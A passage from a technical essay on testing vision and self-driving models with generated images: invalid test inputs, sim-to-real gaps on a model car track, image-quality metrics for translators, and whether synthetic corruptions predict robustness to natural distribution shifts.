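| 6% | 2% | 79 | 76% |
| 1% | 2% | 30 | 34% |

With the same generator, a better model has fewer real failures, so invalid images make up a larger share of its failures. A generator that was adequate for testing last year's model may therefore be too unreliable for its successor. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) cites some evidence of this from an earlier study, in which Riccio and Tonella had people judge images that caused failures. The images were more likely to be invalid when the system under test was good.

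The assumption that models always fail on invalid images is nearly true when an editor erases a pedestrian, because a good detector finds nobody and the test counts that as a miss. In other cases the model may still give the expected answer. If it failed on only half of the invalid images, the false alarms in the 39% example would drop to 24%.

Invalid images build up along a chain. If each of three generators keeps the right answer 95% of the time, independently of the others, the share of valid final images is:

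0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857

If three chained generators each make 5% of images invalid, independently of one another, about 14% of the final images are invalid. If the model being tested fails on all of those and on 10% of the valid ones, 62% of the recorded failures are false alarms. The invalid share would fall to 5% if all three generators went wrong on the same images, such as those of crowded streets, and rise to 15% if no two ever went wrong on the same image.

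Filtering the final images would reduce the share of false alarms from 62% to 18% if the filter were as accurate as the one in *CNS-Bench*, which catches 88% of bad images and wrongly rejects 12% of good ones. It would also discard 23% of the images. This calculation assumes that the filter rejects easy and hard images equally often.

### Passing in simulation and failing on the track

All these checks start from recorded failures, so they miss the opposite error, in which a model passes the generated test and then fails in the real condition. Lambertenghi and colleagues call this false confidence. It is usually more dangerous than a false failure because nobody investigates a pass.

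In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) looked for both errors with a one-sixteenth-scale car that drives around an 11-metre indoor track. A neural network turns the car's camera images into steering angles. They copied the track from a photograph into a Unity simulator and matched the virtual camera's height, lens and frame rate to the real one. They trained three network designs separately for each environment, and each of the six resulting networks then drove 50 laps without leaving the track.

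On those laps, the distributions of steering angles in simulation and on the real track were statistically indistinguishable. This doesn't show that the networks would choose the same angle for matching frames, but it is the kind of agreement that single-image tests are meant to check.

The driving did not match as well. The real car made sharper and more frequent corrections. Its distance from the centre of the road also differed significantly from the simulated car's for all three designs, though for one the difference was negligible in size. The networks were also less certain of their predictions in the real car. The researchers suggest noisier images and the delay between a command and the car's mechanical response as causes. If they had measured only steering angles, they would have concluded that results transfer well.

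They then disturbed the live camera images in both environments with 19 programs like those in ImageNet-C, at five strengths, with one lap for each setting. Adding up the published counts for the three designs gives the number of laps without any failure:

| Disturbance | Laps in each environment | Clean laps in simulation | Clean laps on the real track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
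| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
| Weather | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Contrast, brightness and saturation | 45 | 18 | 7 |
| Compression, pixelation and distortion | 45 | 30 | 35 |

The simulator's results were too optimistic for blur and especially for changes of light, and slightly too pessimistic for the rest. These differences are not visible in the totals, 88 and 79.

The paper's data on individual settings also give an estimate of both errors. Of 86 settings that the car passed in simulation, it failed 25 on the real track, so 29% of the passes gave false confidence. False alarms were rarer. About 18 of the 199 or so settings that it failed in simulation, or 9%, caused no failure on the real track. (The paper's counts of simulated passes differ by two, so these figures are slightly uncertain.)

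Overall, the pass-or-fail result was the same in both environments in about 85% of settings. Much of that agreement could arise by chance, because most laps failed in both environments, and two unrelated sets of results with these failure rates would agree 59% of the time. The paper's own comparison uses a severity score that also depends on where the car left the road. The score was the same in 58% of settings, worse on the real track in 27% and worse in simulation in 15%.

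Adversarial images produced only false alarms. Severity was higher in simulation in 16 of the 36 settings and never higher on the real track. One design completed all 12 real laps cleanly but only four of its simulated laps.

Some of the disagreement may not come from the simulator. The networks in the two environments were trained on different images. Each setting also had only one lap, and a second lap on the same track might have ended differently. The experiment tests whether a simulated camera and car are adequate substitutes for real ones. It can't show whether generated weather is realistic, because the same program drew the fog in both environments.

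Stocco and colleagues also found a way to look for false confidence with fewer real tests. They estimated each network's uncertainty in simulation by switching off random parts of it and measuring how much its predictions varied. Of the tests the networks passed in simulation, repeating only the more uncertain half on the real track would have avoided 44 of 86 real tests and caught 21 of the 25 hidden failures. They set the cut-off using the same runs, so the method might catch fewer failures in new ones.

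### Image quality as a substitute for real tests

Most testers have no matching real track, so they often use a measure of image quality to judge whether a translator has made simulated images realistic enough. *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2024) examines whether 13 such measures predict how a driving model behaves.

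They used two tasks with paired simulated and real images of the same scene. For vehicle detection they had 1,064 pairs of street images, and for lane keeping they matched 197 pairs by hand from the model car's track. They then used CycleGAN and pix2pix, a translator that learns from matched pairs, to make the simulated images look real. The researchers saved each translator early, midway and late in training, and measured how much the tested model's errors on the translated images differed from its errors on the real ones.

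All six versions narrowed the gap for lane keeping, but only the most trained CycleGAN narrowed it for vehicle detection. A translator that works for one task should therefore be tested again before it is used for another.

Some of the measures compare whole sets of images. FID, the most widely used, compares the statistics of features that a network extracts from each set. A higher FID should mean larger prediction errors, but the correlation was 0.64 for lane keeping and only 0.24 for vehicle detection. These correlations come from averages over a handful of translators, so adding a few more translators could change them considerably.

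Other measures compare two individual images. The table shows how three of them correlated with prediction error across the six translators:

| Measure | Direction it should have | Vehicle detection | Lane keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural similarity | Negative | −0.03 to 0.26 | −0.39 to −0.03 |
| Segmentation difference, all relevant classes | Positive | −0.09 to 0.26 | 0.13 to 0.20 |
| Segmentation difference, only vehicles or only road | Positive | 0.15 to 0.57 | 0.31 to 0.44 |

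For vehicle detection, images with higher structural similarity sometimes caused larger errors. The measure in the last row was the only one that worked consistently for both tasks. To compute it, Lambertenghi and Stocco trained a segmentation network on the classes that matter for the task, then compared only the outlines of the vehicles or the road, so mistakes in the sky or the trees don't affect the score.

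Even its best correlation, 0.57, accounts for only about a third of the variation in error between images. That may be enough to choose between translators, but it is too weak to certify a single image or decide whether a particular failure is real.

### Better driving is not always more realistic driving

Closed-loop tests add another way to misjudge a translator. Pahk, Shim and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Sim2Real Image Translation on Lane Keeping Assist System in CARLA*, built a virtual copy of a Korean test track and trained a translator to make CARLA's images look like photographs of the real track. The simulator paused at each step while the translator processed the camera image and the lane-keeping software chose a steering angle.

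With default settings, the translator bent the lane markings enough to affect the driving. The researchers tried four values of one training setting and chose the value that best preserved the edges in the image. This is a sensible precaution, although the four similarity scores ranged only from 0.40 to 0.45.

Translation closed about a third of the gap between simulated and real images on two measures. FID fell from 322 to 241, while a second set of real photographs scored 87. Lane detection accuracy rose from 82.9% to 84.9%, compared with 89.7% on real images. The car also completed every lap with translation but failed twice without it. (The paper gives the success rate without translation as both 71.4% and 80%.) With translation, it stayed closer to the centre of the road in sharp bends. Starting away from the centre of a straight lane, it recovered from seven of ten positions with translation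 and four without it.

Pahk and colleagues conclude that translation made the driving more like reality, but they scored the laps against the centre of the road, not the real car's path. If the real car drifts in sharp bends, a simulated car that doesn't drift is less realistic and creates false confidence. But CARLA's lane markings were fainter than the real ones, so the two failed laps may have been false alarms that translation removed. Measuring how far the real car strayed in the same bends would help decide between these explanations.

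### The evidence in 235 studies

Few studies connect image quality with test results. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 107 compare sensor data or perception and 96 compare driving behaviour, but only 34 report safety outcomes such as collisions. Eight report how often tests pass or how often a driver takes over, called a disengagement.

Of the 61 studies that use measures from more than one of the review's four groups, nine use measures from at least three groups, and three of those use all four. Even a study that uses all four might not show that an error in the images changed the driving and that the change in driving changed the verdict. The review couldn't determine how many studies establish those links.

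A large visual error can be harmless and a small one can cause a failure, depending on the scenario's safety margin. A slightly late detection causes a collision if a simulated car normally stops ten centimetres short of a pedestrian, but not if it normally stops five metres short. The review therefore recommends paired tests that report all four combinations of passing and failing in simulation and reality, with separate results for routine scenarios and those close to failure. Other researchers can rarely compile these results from existing work, because 188 of the 235 studies report no public code, data or tools.

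### Robustness to synthetic and natural changes

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared synthetic and natural tests of classifiers on a much larger scale, running 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. The synthetic conditions included noise, blur, simulated weather and adversarial changes. The natural ones used unmodified photographs that differ from the ImageNet test set because of how they were collected, such as those in ImageNetV2, which repeats the original collection process.

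Better models tend to score higher on every test, so raw accuracy is a poor measure of robustness. The researchers therefore plotted accuracy on the standard test against accuracy on the changed one for 78 ordinary models, and fitted a curve β through the points. A model's effective robustness is its distance above that curve:

ρ = accuracy on the changed test − β(accuracy on the standard test)

Suppose ordinary models that score 76% on ImageNet typically score 64% on new photographs, and those that score 70% typically score 57%. A special training method lowers one model's ImageNet score from 76% to 70% and its score on the new photographs from 64% to 60%. Its effective robustness is now 3 points, because an ordinary model with the same ImageNet score would be expected to get 57%. But its score on the new photographs fell, so the method has made it worse in practice. The researchers call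 this change relative robustness, here −4 points, and argue that a useful method has to be positive on both measures.

They then checked whether models with high effective robustness on synthetic changes also had it on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for noise, blur, weather and similar corruptions, and −0.05 for adversarial changes. Most robustness methods gave little or no benefit on the natural tests. The main exception was training on far more data, but this didn't always help and the gains were small. In the best case on ImageNetV2, it reduced the accuracy loss from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

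This is strong evidence against using an average over many corruptions as a general robustness score, but weaker evidence against testing for snow with generated snow, because ImageNetV2 doesn't isolate snow, fog or darkness. Taori and colleagues say that particular synthetic changes might predict particular natural ones. In their data, brightness and blur predicted some natural tests better than the average did, although training on those changes added little effective robustness.

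Other researchers reached mixed conclusions at about the same time. Djolonga and co-workers tested 40 models on the same natural changes and largely agreed. Hendrycks and co-workers, however, improved accuracy on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, by training on heavily distorted photographs. Taori and colleagues confirmed the benefit, measuring 11.2 points of effective robustness when they combined the method with AugMix. Paintings differ from photographs mainly in texture and style, which the distortions also change, so the benefit may depend on how closely the synthetic change resembles the natural one.

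A more recent study compares similar conditions directly. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, took segmentation models trained on German street photographs and tested them on synthetic corruptions at medium severity and on ACDC's real bad-weather photographs. The table shows how closely the models' scores on the two tests correlated:

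| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The result for snow is encouraging, particularly since the synthetic snow looks different from real snow to a person. Frost, which overlays a picture of ice, predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, possibly because the fog program doesn't account for distance. The low figure for night is less surprising, because the brightness program makes photographs lighter.

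The 0.76 here and the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found don't contradict each other, because Agnihotri and colleagues correlate raw scores without adjusting for how good each model is overall. In Taori and colleagues' data, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, so any test on which better models score higher would also correlate with ImageNetV2 accuracy, whether or not it measured robustness. Subtracting the score predicted from each segmentation model's clear-weather accuracy would show how much of the 0.87 correlation for snow remains.

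*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) uses the same kind of comparison to argue that researchers no longer need to photograph such conditions. The low correlation for fog is enough to make that claim too strong. A correlation across models can help a team choose the segmentation model likely to do best in snow, but it doesn't show which of that model's failures are real. ACDC also has clear-weather photographs of the places it shows in bad weather, so researchers could add synthetic snow to those and compare a model's failures on the real and synthetic snow images of each place.
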